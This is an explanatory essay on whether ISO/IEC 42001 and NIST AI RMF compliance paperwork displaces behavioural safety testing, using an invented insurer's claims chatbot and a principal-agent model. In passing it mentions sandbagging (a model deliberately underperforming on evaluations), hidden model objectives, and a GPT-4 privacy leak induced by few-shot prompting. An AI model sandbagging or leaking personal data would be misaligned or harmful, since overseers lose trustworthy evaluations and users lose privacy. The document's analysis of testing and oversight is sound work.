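# Does documentation-centred AI compliance crowd out behavioural safety testing?

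## What are documentation-centred compliance and behavioural testing, and what would crowding out mean?

A company that builds or uses an AI system can offer documents or test results as evidence that the system is safe. Documentation-centred compliance means showing conformity mainly through policies, registers, assessments and records. These cover who is responsible for the system, which risks staff have listed, and what rules they follow when they change something. Behavioural safety testing means running a model or product on chosen inputs or tasks, including hostile ones, and measuring whether it does harmful or unwanted things.

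Much of the documentation follows either ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and reviews itself, but it sets no performance level for the organisation's products. An outside body can certify an organisation against it. The NIST AI RMF, published by the US standards agency, is voluntary and has no certificate. It is built on four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the NIST framework governs the work of managing risk over a system's life, while the ISO standard governs the organisation's own processes.

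*Auditing large language models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between governance audits, which examine an organisation's procedures, incentives and division of duties, and technology audits, which examine the system itself, for instance by querying it repeatedly and observing the outputs.

### The compliance file

In an invented example, an insurer puts a chatbot on its website to answer policyholders' questions about claims, such as whether a policy covers storm damage, which papers to send and when the money will arrive. A software firm, the developer, built the chatbot on a large language model and sold it to the insurer. The insurer is both the deployer and the developer's customer.

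The insurer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so its staff put together a file. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), determines most of what the file contains. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities, naming the head of claims as the chatbot's owner. A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. An impact assessment covers how the chatbot's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. A statement of applicability lists the controls the insurer applies and justifies those it leaves out. A designated manager accepts whatever risk remains.

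One row of that register lists the risk that the chatbot tells a policyholder that the policy covers a loss when it doesn't. The consequence is rated high and the likelihood low, and the treatment is that a claims handler confirms every decision before payment. The row looks the same whether the "low" rating is based on two thousand trial conversations or a twenty-minute meeting.

### Who stands behind the certificate

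The international standards body ISO wrote ISO/IEC 42001 with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, but it does not issue certificates. Independent certification bodies do, and accreditation bodies check them, though accreditation is not compulsory. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes BSI as the first certification body that UKAS accredited for this standard. So if BSI certified the insurer, UKAS would vouch for BSI and BSI would vouch for the insurer's management system, but neither would vouch for the chatbot.

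The rules for certification bodies make this explicit. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces many of them. The certification audit has two stages, followed by surveillance audits in the first and second years and a new audit in the third. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the insurer may not put the certification mark on a product or a laboratory test report. A companion standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), also bars them from advising the clients they certify on AI management or risk management.

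A certificate establishes that there is a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. For the same reason, *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, separates the conformity check from the evaluation of the machine.

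The link between an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a company's product can be weak. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger company, and that a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operating, provided it can show procedures, policies and governance structures. Such a company may not yet have a chatbot to test.

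### The behavioural test

A tester of the claims chatbot starts with ordinary questions that have known answers. Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed did this in *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) with a prototype that helps agents of Safety Insurance, a regional US insurer, look up policies. They picked live policies at random, asked about them in several phrasings and checked the replies against the records. The prototype answered 1,118 of 1,200 questions correctly, or about 93%. It did much worse at finding a customer's policy number (80.7%) than at naming a policy's billing plan (99.3%), mostly because many customers share a name.

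Deciding an insurance claim takes more than lookup, and a tester can change one fact in a claim to see whether the decision changes as it should. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 claim files built this way, grouped into families of a base case and its altered versions. Six language models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. When the amount also had to be right, the range fell to 48% to 73%. Accuracy on single rules reached 95%, but no model got every applicable rule right in more than 37% of cases. All of these figures correctly describe the same models on the same task, so an entry in the insurer's file that reads "accuracy tested: 95%" would mean little to a reader who didn't know what the tester counted.

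Testing also covers questions that the chatbot should refuse. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a single narrow job each and sent them permitted questions, plainly off-limits questions, and off-limits questions disguised as part of the job. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of permitted questions accepted, A, and the average of the two refusal rates, R, or 2AR/(A + R). The harmonic mean stays low unless both parts are high, so a chatbot can't get a good score by refusing everything. Llama-3.3, an older open model, accepted 99.6% of permitted questions. It refused 69.7% of the plainly off-limits questions but only 4.2% of the disguised ones, which makes R about 37% and the score about 54%.

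An off-topic answer is often harmless, of course. A leak of personal data is not, and here Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show the whole path from a line in a risk register to a test result. They used published figures for an early version of GPT-4 that had email addresses placed in its context. Asked outright for an address, the model never disclosed one. After one example of a disclosure in the prompt, it disclosed in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. The three rates translate into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, here an E. (The average rate is 45%, which would have hidden both the firm refusal at the start and the collapse after it.)

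Such counts describe how a system behaved on the inputs tested. *Position* (2026) argues that neither these counts nor process checks can settle deeper questions, such as whether a model has hidden objectives.

### Documents that record tests and documents that stand in for them

Testing also produces documents, so extensive documentation does not by itself show that testing is missing. ISO/IEC's definition of documented information includes both "documentation", created so that the organisation can operate, and "records", which are evidence of results achieved. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the records of a tested product: fixed sets of questions with approved answers, reports comparing a new version with the old one, and notes from red-team exercises, in which people attack the system on purpose. Model cards are also records of this kind.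 *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes them as reports of a model's intended use, evaluation conditions and performance across groups.

A rough way to sort the pages in the insurer's file is by whether the staff could have written them, word for word, without ever switching the chatbot on. They could have written the AI policy that way, but not the red-team notes, unless they made them up. The risk register could be either kind, and in documents like it a judgement can take the place of a measurement unnoticed.

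Even records of real tests go out of date. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a model card that reports a 3% rate of invented answers and stays unchanged while the rate in use climbs to 9%. Also, some of what is called evaluation isn't behavioural testing. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) recounts that when the company TVS SCS UK brought its in-house AI assistant under ISO/IEC 42001, it set an evaluation objective and pursued it through periodic feedback interviews with staff. Such interviews can show whether people find an assistant useful, but not how often it gives way to a hostile prompt.

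### Crowding out and its rivals

Documentation work crowds out testing when it causes an organisation to test less than it otherwise would. Such a claim is hard to check because we can't observe how much the organisation would have tested without that work.

Suppose the insurer ran 2,000 test conversations with its chatbot last year and 3,000 this year, while working towards its certificate. If it would have run 5,000 without the documentation work, because the chatbot could now approve payments, then that work crowded out 2,000 conversations even though testing increased. Compliance can also lead to more testing than there would have been, even when the total falls. Testing might drop to 1,500 because the product had settled down, but it would have dropped to 1,000 without the auditor's upcoming visit. If an insurer never tested and never would have, its file may mislead people but hasn't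 crowded out any testing.

There are two alternatives to the crowding-out account. In the first, documentation leads to testing, because whoever has to fill in the likelihood column asks the engineers for a figure, and the engineers run a test to get it. In the second, the two are unrelated, because the compliance staff write the file, the engineers test or don't, and neither group affects what the other does. All three accounts could be true of different companies at once, and the average effect across the industry might then be near zero even though some companies had large effects in each direction.

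The worry is that a company will drop serious tests of its AI if a certificate satisfies the people asking for proof of safety. The company has limited money and attention for providing that proof. It can plan for a certificate and show it to anyone who asks, whereas a serious test may reveal problems that somebody then has to fix. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes the resulting habit, in which most teams treat compliance as a documentation exercise, made of risk registers and slide decks, with no connection to the code that trains the model.

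The opposing view is that good documentation gets tests run and acted on. In companies with no management system, testing tends to lapse. An engineer who cares about it sets up a good set of tests, then changes jobs, and within a year nobody runs them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends placing red-teaming inside an ISO/IEC 42001 system so that it outlives changes of staff, supplier and product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* adds that without governance policies even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice. *Auditing large language models* points out that monitoring a product after release depends on the company having a monitoring plan, which only an audit of the organisation can verify. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) calls for every control to produce something an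 outsider can verify, such as a log or an evaluation report, instead of a bare statement of compliance.

### Four claims that evidence can check

As it stands, the worry is too broad to confirm or refute in one go. It contains four narrower claims.

1. The standards ask for little testing. This is a matter of reading the texts and the rules for auditors. The claim holds if an organisation could pass its certification audit with a product that nobody had ever attacked or measured. It fails if the standards require tests whose results the auditor must see, with no way to opt out through the statement of applicability. Even if true, it doesn't amount to crowding out, since a standard that leaves testing alone hasn't thereby reduced it. It matters because the other three claims lose most of their force if a certificate already guarantees serious testing.

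2. Documentation takes staff and money from testing. The best evidence would be budgets and working hours from the same companies before and after they took up a standard, set beside similar companies that did not. Testing hours that fell behind those of the comparison group would support the claim. Separate budgets, or hours that rose together, would count against it. Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones won't do, because the certified ones may have been more careful, or richer, to begin with (a selection effect).

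3. Customers accept certificates in place of results. Here the insurer is the customer, and the evidence lies in its purchasing questionnaires and contracts. Does it ask the developer for error rates on disguised questions, or does it stop asking once it has seen a certificate? Buyers who routinely want both would refute the claim. UKAS promotes accredited certification as a way to show customers and regulators that a competent, impartial body has assessed the management system, which is accurate, but a hurried buyer could easily take it for more.

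4. Regulators do the same. Laws that give a company a defence for following a named framework, whatever its test results, would support this claim, and laws that demand test results from certified and uncertified companies alike would count against it. Examiners' working papers matter as well. A draft tool from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lets an insurer describe its AI governance in either a narrative or a checklist, and has separate exhibits for the details of high-risk systems and for the data behind the models. A form like that shows what examiners may ask for. Whether they would press our insurer for test results after it had handed over a certificate is something only the record of actual examinations could settle.

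## How much testing do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide how it will check its AI systems and to document that decision, but lets the organisation choose how much to test, which methods to use and what counts as a pass. The NIST framework calls for testing much more explicitly, but it is voluntary.

### Clauses 4 to 10

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses have the same numbers, titles and core wording as those in ISO's other management-system standards, including the ones for quality and information security, so an insurer already certified to one of those standards will find them familiar.

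The insurer would apply these clauses to its claims chatbot roughly as follows. Under clause 4 it sets out what the chatbot is for, whom it affects, what role the insurer has (here, deployer) and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Under clause 5 top management adopts the AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, which covers planning, staff set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the chatbot against them, choose treatments, plan the impact assessment and set objectives. Clause 7 covers resources, skills and document control. Under clause 8 the insurer carries out the plans. Under clause 9 it monitors, measures, audits itself and reports to management, and under clause 10 it corrects any problems it found.

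Testing could come in at two points. Clause 6.1.1 requires the insurer to plan how it will judge whether its risk treatments work. In the insurer's register, the treatment for a wrong answer about cover is to have a claims handler confirm every decision before payment, so the insurer has to plan how to find out whether handlers catch the chatbot's mistakes. The clause would allow staff to insert known mistakes into the process and count how many get through, or to read through the year's complaints.

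The other point concerns clause 9.1, on monitoring and measurement, whose requirements depend heavily on the meaning of "performance". ISO/IEC defines it as a measurable result and notes that findings may be qualitative and that the word can refer to the results of using AI systems or those of the management system, depending on context. Both the chatbot's error rate and the share of risk reviews that staff finished on time therefore count as performance.

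### One control in thirty-eight

The more specific demands are in Annex A, a list of controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), lists a heading for each control in its contents. Five are about resources, five about data and four about impact assessment. One, A.6.2.4, is about checking that a system meets its specification (verification) and does the job its users need (validation). Another, A.6.2.6, covers operation and monitoring. Adversarial testing does not appear in any heading.

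Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a software vendor's paraphrase of the verification control, says the organisation has to document its verification and validation procedures and specify how and when it will use them. Staff then have to carry out the procedures because an auditor will check whether they did, and undemanding procedures are easier to carry out.

The impact assessment, which ISO/IEC defines as a formal, documented process, can also be done without testing. Someone assessing the claims chatbot might test whether it gives worse answers to policyholders who write in broken English, or might reason that it probably doesn't and write that down. Either would count as evaluating the effect, although a sceptical auditor might ask what the reasoning is based on.

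Monitoring means "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity", so a dashboard showing whether the chatbot is online would meet the definition. If the insurer wants to do more, it will find little agreement on how. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or changes the underlying technology. The insurer faces this problem every time the developer moves the chatbot to a newer language model.

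An organisation can also use its statement of applicability to exclude controls in Annex A. ISO/IEC accepts that an organisation's role can determine how far the controls apply. The insurer did not build the chatbot, so it could exclude A.6.2.4 on the ground that verification was the developer's job, and rely on the control on suppliers instead. The developer may well have tested the chatbot, but perhaps on another insurer's policies, and it may hold no certificate of its own.

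This freedom is limited, because the statement of applicability has to reflect every risk the insurer identified and the measures against it. The insurer therefore can't list a risk and then do nothing about it, although it needs no measures for risks that nobody identified.

### Who sets the pass mark

The organisation decides how much testing to do. The insurer sets its own AI objectives and its own criteria for acceptable risk. The definitions also depend on the organisation's choices. ISO/IEC defines data quality as meeting "the organization's data requirements", and effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carried out its plans and got the results it planned. An insurer that tolerates 5% wrong answers and one that tolerates 25% could both conform if each can explain its figure and keeps to it.

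Outside requirements can narrow the choice. Since the AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, a law or contract that fixed a maximum error rate would bind the insurer through its own management system. But ISO/IEC 42001 adds no figure, and it makes no testing standard compulsory. The only other document that it incorporates is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. (CEN, the European standards body, adopted the text in March 2026 without modification, so the European edition is no stricter.)

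Other ISO standards describe testing methods. The AIQI Consortium recommends ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11 as reference points for evaluating performance, and mentions work in progress on detecting hallucinations, the invented answers that language models sometimes give. The draft specification ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence*, gives guidance on verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The insurer may use any of these to satisfy A.6.2.4, but it may also satisfy the control by having a claims manager try out the chatbot for an afternoon.

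### What happens in the audit

First the certification body agrees the scope with the insurer and works out how many days the audit will take. According to the AIQI Consortium, the audit's length depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system and on the insurer's experience with other standards. The insurer must also report any relevant information that it can't show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certification body decides it can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit can't take place until the insurer grants access. An auditor who considers test results essential can therefore insist on seeing them.

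In stage one, the auditor examines the documents. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025), a brochure from an accredited certification body, calls this the documentation audit. For the chatbot, the auditor reads the policy, risk register, impact assessment and statement of applicability, and also the verification procedure if the insurer kept that control. The auditor looks for gaps, such as a listed risk with no treatment.

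In stage two, the implementation audit, the auditor checks whether staff do what they wrote down. As in other management-system audits, the auditor interviews people, watches them work and reads a sample of the records. For example, the auditor might ask for the test records for three of the past year's updates to the chatbot. If one is missing, that is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, and the insurer has to correct it. If all three are there and show the chatbot passing an easy test, the auditor has more difficulty finding fault.

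The insurer then gets its certificate, and the cycle of surveillance audits begins. The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability behind it, so a customer can ask for that document to check whether the auditors looked at verification. The statement would show whether the verification control applied, but not any test results. Between audits, the developer might replace the language model several times, and the insurer has to rely on its own monitoring to notice any change in the answers.

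The audit concerns the management system, which an auditor can certify without asking the chatbot any questions. The auditor may still ask for a demonstration, and the AIQI Consortium notes that technical experts may help auditors assess an AI system against evaluation criteria.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

So the strength of an audit depends a good deal on who does it. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the companion standard for certification bodies, sets the minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year of experience with AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience amounting to ten audit days or three management-system audits. To lead the team, an auditor must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three such audits. Because few people have yet audited AI management systems, three audits of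 information-security systems may stand in for three AI ones during a transition period that can last into 2027.

The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and how organisations implement it. It must also know about risk and impact assessment, bias, data quality, software development and machine learning. If there are signs that the client's AI seriously harmed someone, the team must be able to trace them back to the responsible part of the management system. An auditor who meets these requirements should be able to read a test report critically, but the requirements don't include skill in red-teaming.

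KPMG offers to design clients' management systems and, as a certification body, to certify such systems, but under the ban on advising clients it could not do both for the same client. The ban also limits what auditors may say during an audit. ISO/IEC rules allow them to point out opportunities for improvement but not to recommend specific solutions. An auditor who thinks the insurer's questions are too easy can therefore tell the insurer, but can't supply better ones.

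The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a scheme that certifies products to use the management-system certificate "to avoid double tests". Read narrowly, this spares a company from having two bodies examine the same procedures. But if the people running a product scheme read it broadly, they might accept the certificate where they would otherwise have tested the product.

### The NIST framework

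The NIST framework is much more direct about testing. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states under Measure, one of the four functions it sets out, that "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation." The same passage calls for rigorous software testing, comparison with benchmarks, and measures of uncertainty for the results.

NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and 13 of these subcategories deal with evaluating the AI system. Measure 2.3 calls for performance criteria to be "measured qualitatively or quantitatively" and demonstrated in conditions similar to those of deployment. Measure 2.6, on safety, is stricter. The developer or deployer has to show that the system is safe, that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly when made to operate beyond the limits of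 its knowledge. Measure 2.7 calls for "security and resilience" to be evaluated and documented. Other subcategories cover privacy, fairness, behaviour in production and, in Measure 2.13, how well the tests themselves work. Measure 1.3 also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers.

An insurer that did all of this would test its chatbot far more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But it can do much less and still say it uses the NIST framework. NIST writes that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may select from the categories and subcategories. Each organisation sets the risk tolerance in Measure 2.6 for itself. The word "qualitatively" would allow staff feedback interviews like those TVS SCS UK used for its assistant. Measure 1.1 lets users leave a risk unmeasured if they document the omission,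 and NIST adds in its Playbook of suggested actions that they should justify it. This resembles the statement of applicability in ISO/IEC 42001, except that no auditor reads the justification.

Unless a law, contract or customer requires more, a company could work carefully through Govern and Map, do almost nothing under Measure and still claim to follow the NIST AI RMF. It could also reuse its ISO paperwork. A comparison table on NIST's website matches Govern 4.3, which covers organisational practices that enable AI testing, with ISO's guidance on verification and validation.

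### The profiles and the revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. It covers twelve areas of risk and has, by Dhiman's count, more than two hundred suggested actions. Several are about testing. The copy at myctrl.tools lists four under Measure 2.3 alone: considering how a base model does on benchmarks before choosing it for further training, evaluating claims about capabilities with empirically validated methods, sharing pre-deployment test results with others involved, and using a purpose-built test environment such as NIST's Dioptra.

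Sharing test results is the most useful of these actions for the insurer. If the developer did this, the insurer would receive a test report with the chatbot and could see whether the developer had tested it on anything like the insurer's own policies. But these actions are suggestions too, and the profile lets organisations choose those that fit their goals and priorities.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a profile by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. It is written mainly for companies that build large general-purpose models, and it lists steps that its users should regard as a minimum. These include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and using red teams and adversarial testing, as part of extensive interaction with the model, to find dangerous capabilities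 and vulnerabilities. The developer revisits all of these steps whenever it decides whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment, so a bad test result can stop a release.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers keep tracking risks that nobody can yet measure. Version 1.1 of their profile covers sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could in an evaluation of its dangerous abilities, in more detail than the previous version. The profile is the most demanding of the texts considered here, but it has the least force, because a university centre published it and a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule. It applies more directly to the company that trained the language model than to the insurer, although Barrett and colleagues expect downstream developers to benefit too.

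NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains in use. The only changes announced so far have little to do with testing. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would affect, for example, the subcategory on the environmental impact of training models, but would give no reason to change those on performance, safety and security. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes as guidance for operators on specific risk-management practices.

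NIST is doing its newer work on testing outside the risk framework. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about evaluating uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. The notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI. A company could follow the risk framework fully without reading this draft.

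### Eight errors in two hundred questions

Suppose the head of claims, as the chatbot's owner, sets an error limit of 5% on 200 scripted questions. The chatbot gets eight wrong, which is 4%, and the owner records a pass. All the questions were polite and sensible, and nobody tried to trick the chatbot.

How much do eight errors in 200 tell us about the chatbot's true error rate? If the questions were a random draw from everything that policyholders ask, the usual way to answer is with a 95% confidence interval. With p for the observed error rate (0.04), n for the number of questions (200) and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for the two ends is

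(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives about 2% and 7.7%. The limit of 5% lies well inside that range, so the chatbot may be breaking it. In fact, a chatbot with a true error rate of 7% would make ten errors or fewer on such a test, and so pass, about one time in six. To get the whole interval below 5%, the chatbot could make at most three errors in 200 questions. At the same 4% error rate, the insurer would need a little over 1,800 questions.

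Even this is generous, because the interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. The insurer's staff wrote the questions, and a policyholder with a flooded kitchen will word theirs differently, which no formula can correct for.

Whether an auditor would have grounds to object depends on how the insurer worded its criteria. If the limit applies to the score on these 200 questions, the chatbot met it and the record is in order. If the criterion is that the chatbot misinforms fewer than 5% of the policyholders who use it, the auditor can object that the test doesn't establish this. The auditor could also ask what the eight errors were, because the risk register rates a false promise of cover as high in consequence, and eight of those would be more serious than eight wrong telephone numbers.

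An auditor can more easily fault the insurer for not testing hostile prompts if the insurer had already recognised the danger. If the register lists manipulation by users as a risk, and the insurer named testing as the measure against it, the absence of any such test is a plain nonconformity. If the register never mentions manipulation, the auditor has to argue that the insurer should have thought of it. The auditor would have some basis for this, because the insurer has to determine risks according to the context in which it uses the system, and this chatbot is open to anyone with a web browser. ISO/IEC also counts as a requirement whatever is "generally implied" by custom or common practice, and an auditor might argue that trying to trick a public chatbot before launch has become common practice. But the insurer can dispute this, and the auditor may settle for noting an opportunity for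 improvement.

Under the NIST framework, the same test has more obvious shortcomings. The 4% figure should come with a measure of uncertainty but doesn't. The scripted questions may not match deployment conditions, and nobody checked whether the chatbot fails safely under pressure or resists an attack. The insurer could respond by testing more or by documenting that it chose not to measure those risks, and no outside body would check which it did.

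Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly reply that it is meant to govern organisations of any size and in any business. A hospital and a shop with a recommendation engine need different limits, so a single figure for both would be useless. The standard does provide a named person who has to set a limit, a record of whether the chatbot met it, and a duty to remove the cause of a failure and stop it from happening again. An insurer with no management system might never have written the 200 questions. A good auditor can also challenge weak criteria by asking why the limit is 5%, why the insurer chose these questions, and what happened the last time a policyholder complained about a false promise of cover.

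The point about purpose seems right, but accepting it means accepting most of the first claim. An insurer could be certified with a chatbot that nobody had tested with hostile prompts. If nobody had measured the chatbot at all, the insurer would need a persuasive justification in its statement of applicability, which is easier for a company that bought its chatbot than for one that built it. ISO/IEC 42006 makes a good auditor more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since it requires only one year of AI-related experience. One auditor might record the lack of hostile prompts as a nonconformity and make the insurer address it before certification. Another might list it as an opportunity for improvement and certify the insurer anyway, and customers would see the same certificate in both cases.

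## How could paperwork reduce testing, and how could it increase it?

In an economic model of how people divide their effort between competing tasks, whether paperwork reduces or increases testing depends mostly on one number.

### Two tasks and one budget

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' standardised test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when a school can measure part of the work well.

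In their model, the worker adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more effort equals its cost to the worker. That cost may depend on how much effort the worker is already putting into the other tasks.

A small version of the model fits the insurer with the claims chatbot. The insurer puts effort p into documentation and effort t into testing. A unit of documentation brings a reward b_p, such as business from customers who wanted to see a certificate. A unit of testing brings b_t, which might come from customers who wanted to see test results, or from mistakes that staff caught before they cost the insurer money. The insurer's costs are

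½p² + ½t² + γpt

Because of the squared terms, each task gets harder to expand as the insurer does more of it. γ (gamma), a number between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks affect each other. Documentation makes extra testing harder if γ is positive and easier if it is negative.

The insurer chooses p and t to make b_p·p + b_t·t, minus the costs, as large as possible. Setting the derivative for each task to zero gives

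b_p = p + γt

b_t = t + γp

From the first equation, p = b_p − γt. Putting this into the second gives b_t = t + γb_p − γ²t, and so

t = (b_t − γb_p) / (1 − γ²)

The denominator is always positive. A higher reward for documentation therefore reduces testing if γ is positive and increases it if γ is negative. With b_t fixed at 1, doubling b_p has these effects:

| γ | Testing when b_p = 0.5 | Testing when b_p = 1 |
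|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |

In the first row, the insurer starts with one unit of testing and no documentation, because the reward for documentation isn't worth the effort. After that reward doubles, the insurer does two-thirds of a unit of each. Its staff do a third more work in total but a third less testing. If b_p reached 2, they would stop testing. In the middle row, compliance staff and engineers don't affect each other.

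These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody appears to have estimated γ for an AI company.

### What decides the sign of γ

Shared staff make γ positive. If the same engineers test the chatbot and write its impact assessment, time spent on the assessment leaves less for testing. A shared budget has the same effect. A fixed launch date makes the conflict worse because the insurer can't delay the launch until both are done.

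At the extreme, γ equals 1 and only the total amount of work affects the cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can see whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care. For a flat fee, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide it between punctuality and care as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all the work into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

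Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest, as a remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company with a compliance team and a separate testing team has roughly done this. The two teams no longer compete for the same hours, although they may still compete for money, and the compliance team will still interrupt the engineers with questions.

Several documents in the insurer's file could make γ negative. An inventory of AI systems helps because nobody can test a chatbot they don't know the company has. A named owner can give testers access, tell them what the chatbot is supposed to answer and get faults fixed. If the insurer has to keep a record of each test, next year's tester can reuse the questions and the approved answers.

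A document's effect on testing depends a good deal on its purpose. *Artefacts of risk management*, an article in the London School of Economics magazine Risk&Regulation, contrasts checklists like those of the surgeon Atul Gawande, which help manage the risk itself, with records that let somebody judge performance afterwards. Risk registers fall between the two. For the chatbot, a list of hostile prompts that worked last time reduces the work of the next test, while a quarterly chart of how many risk reviews staff completed mostly takes up time, so γ can differ between pages of the same file.

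The effect of paperwork on testing can also change over time. In the year before its first certification audit, the insurer writes all its documents from scratch, and testing may suffer. A year later, the testers can use the inventory that this work produced. A study of testing hours would need to cover both years, because the first year alone would overstate the harm and a study that started in the second would miss it.

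The sign of γ determines whether rewarding paperwork reduces or increases testing only if b_t stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the auditor won't accept the file without serious test results, so some of the reward for the certificate is a reward for testing. If b_t rises from 1 to 1.25 while b_p rises from 0.5 to 1, the insurer tests as much as before. Now suppose γ is −0.5 because a good inventory makes testing easier, but customers who see a certificate stop asking for test results. If b_t drops from 1 to 0.75 with the same rise in b_p, the insurer again tests as much as before, and a larger drop in b_t would reduce testing.

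The model also bears on how much credit a regulator should give for documents when it can't observe testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that you can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If we assume the company has its own reasons to do some testing, and ignore its aversion to risk, their formula makes the best reward for documentation equal to the value of documentation minus γ times the value of testing. If a unit of each is worth 1 to the public, the reward should be 0.5 when γ is 0.5, and 1.5 when γ is −0.5. A regulator that doesn't know the sign of γ could easily give three times as much credit for a certificate as it should, or a third as much. It would do better to find a way to observe the tests and reward them directly, since a higher b_t increases testing whatever γ is.

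### Ritual, decoupling and safety work

The model takes the rewards as given. Sociologists have tried to explain why people reward documents, and what happens inside organisations when they do.

One explanation, which the accounting scholar Michael Power made well known in the 1990s, is that auditing becomes a ritual. An audit can reassure people even if the auditor checked only the organisation's system of controls and never the work itself. An organisation has to leave a trail of records to be auditable. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power argues that the logic of this audit trail helps create the conditions for its own expansion.

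If this is right, AI companies' files should grow from year to year even when their products are no riskier. Companies should also come to prefer tests that leave a tidy record. Two hundred scripted questions with a pass mark are easy to file, whereas a week of a clever attacker trying odd things on the chatbot is harder to summarise. Companies might then run as many tests as before but do less of the kind most likely to find something new. But Power also holds that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it, so the theory gives stronger grounds for expecting more paperwork than for expecting less testing.

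A second explanation is decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, staff skip the test that the insurer's procedure requires after every update. In means–ends decoupling, they run every test on schedule, but the tests have little to do with whether policyholders get correct answers. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential form, because organisations under pressure to be accountable do what their policies require even where nobody knows whether it works. They expect such organisations to become more complex, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their core goals.

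The diversion of resources is close to crowding out if safe products are among a company's core goals. Bromley and Powell reviewed research on organisations in general, so their conclusions are a hypothesis for AI companies. Skipped tests leave gaps in the records that an auditor can find, but with means–ends decoupling the records are complete, and the problem shows up only when someone compares them with the answers policyholders received.

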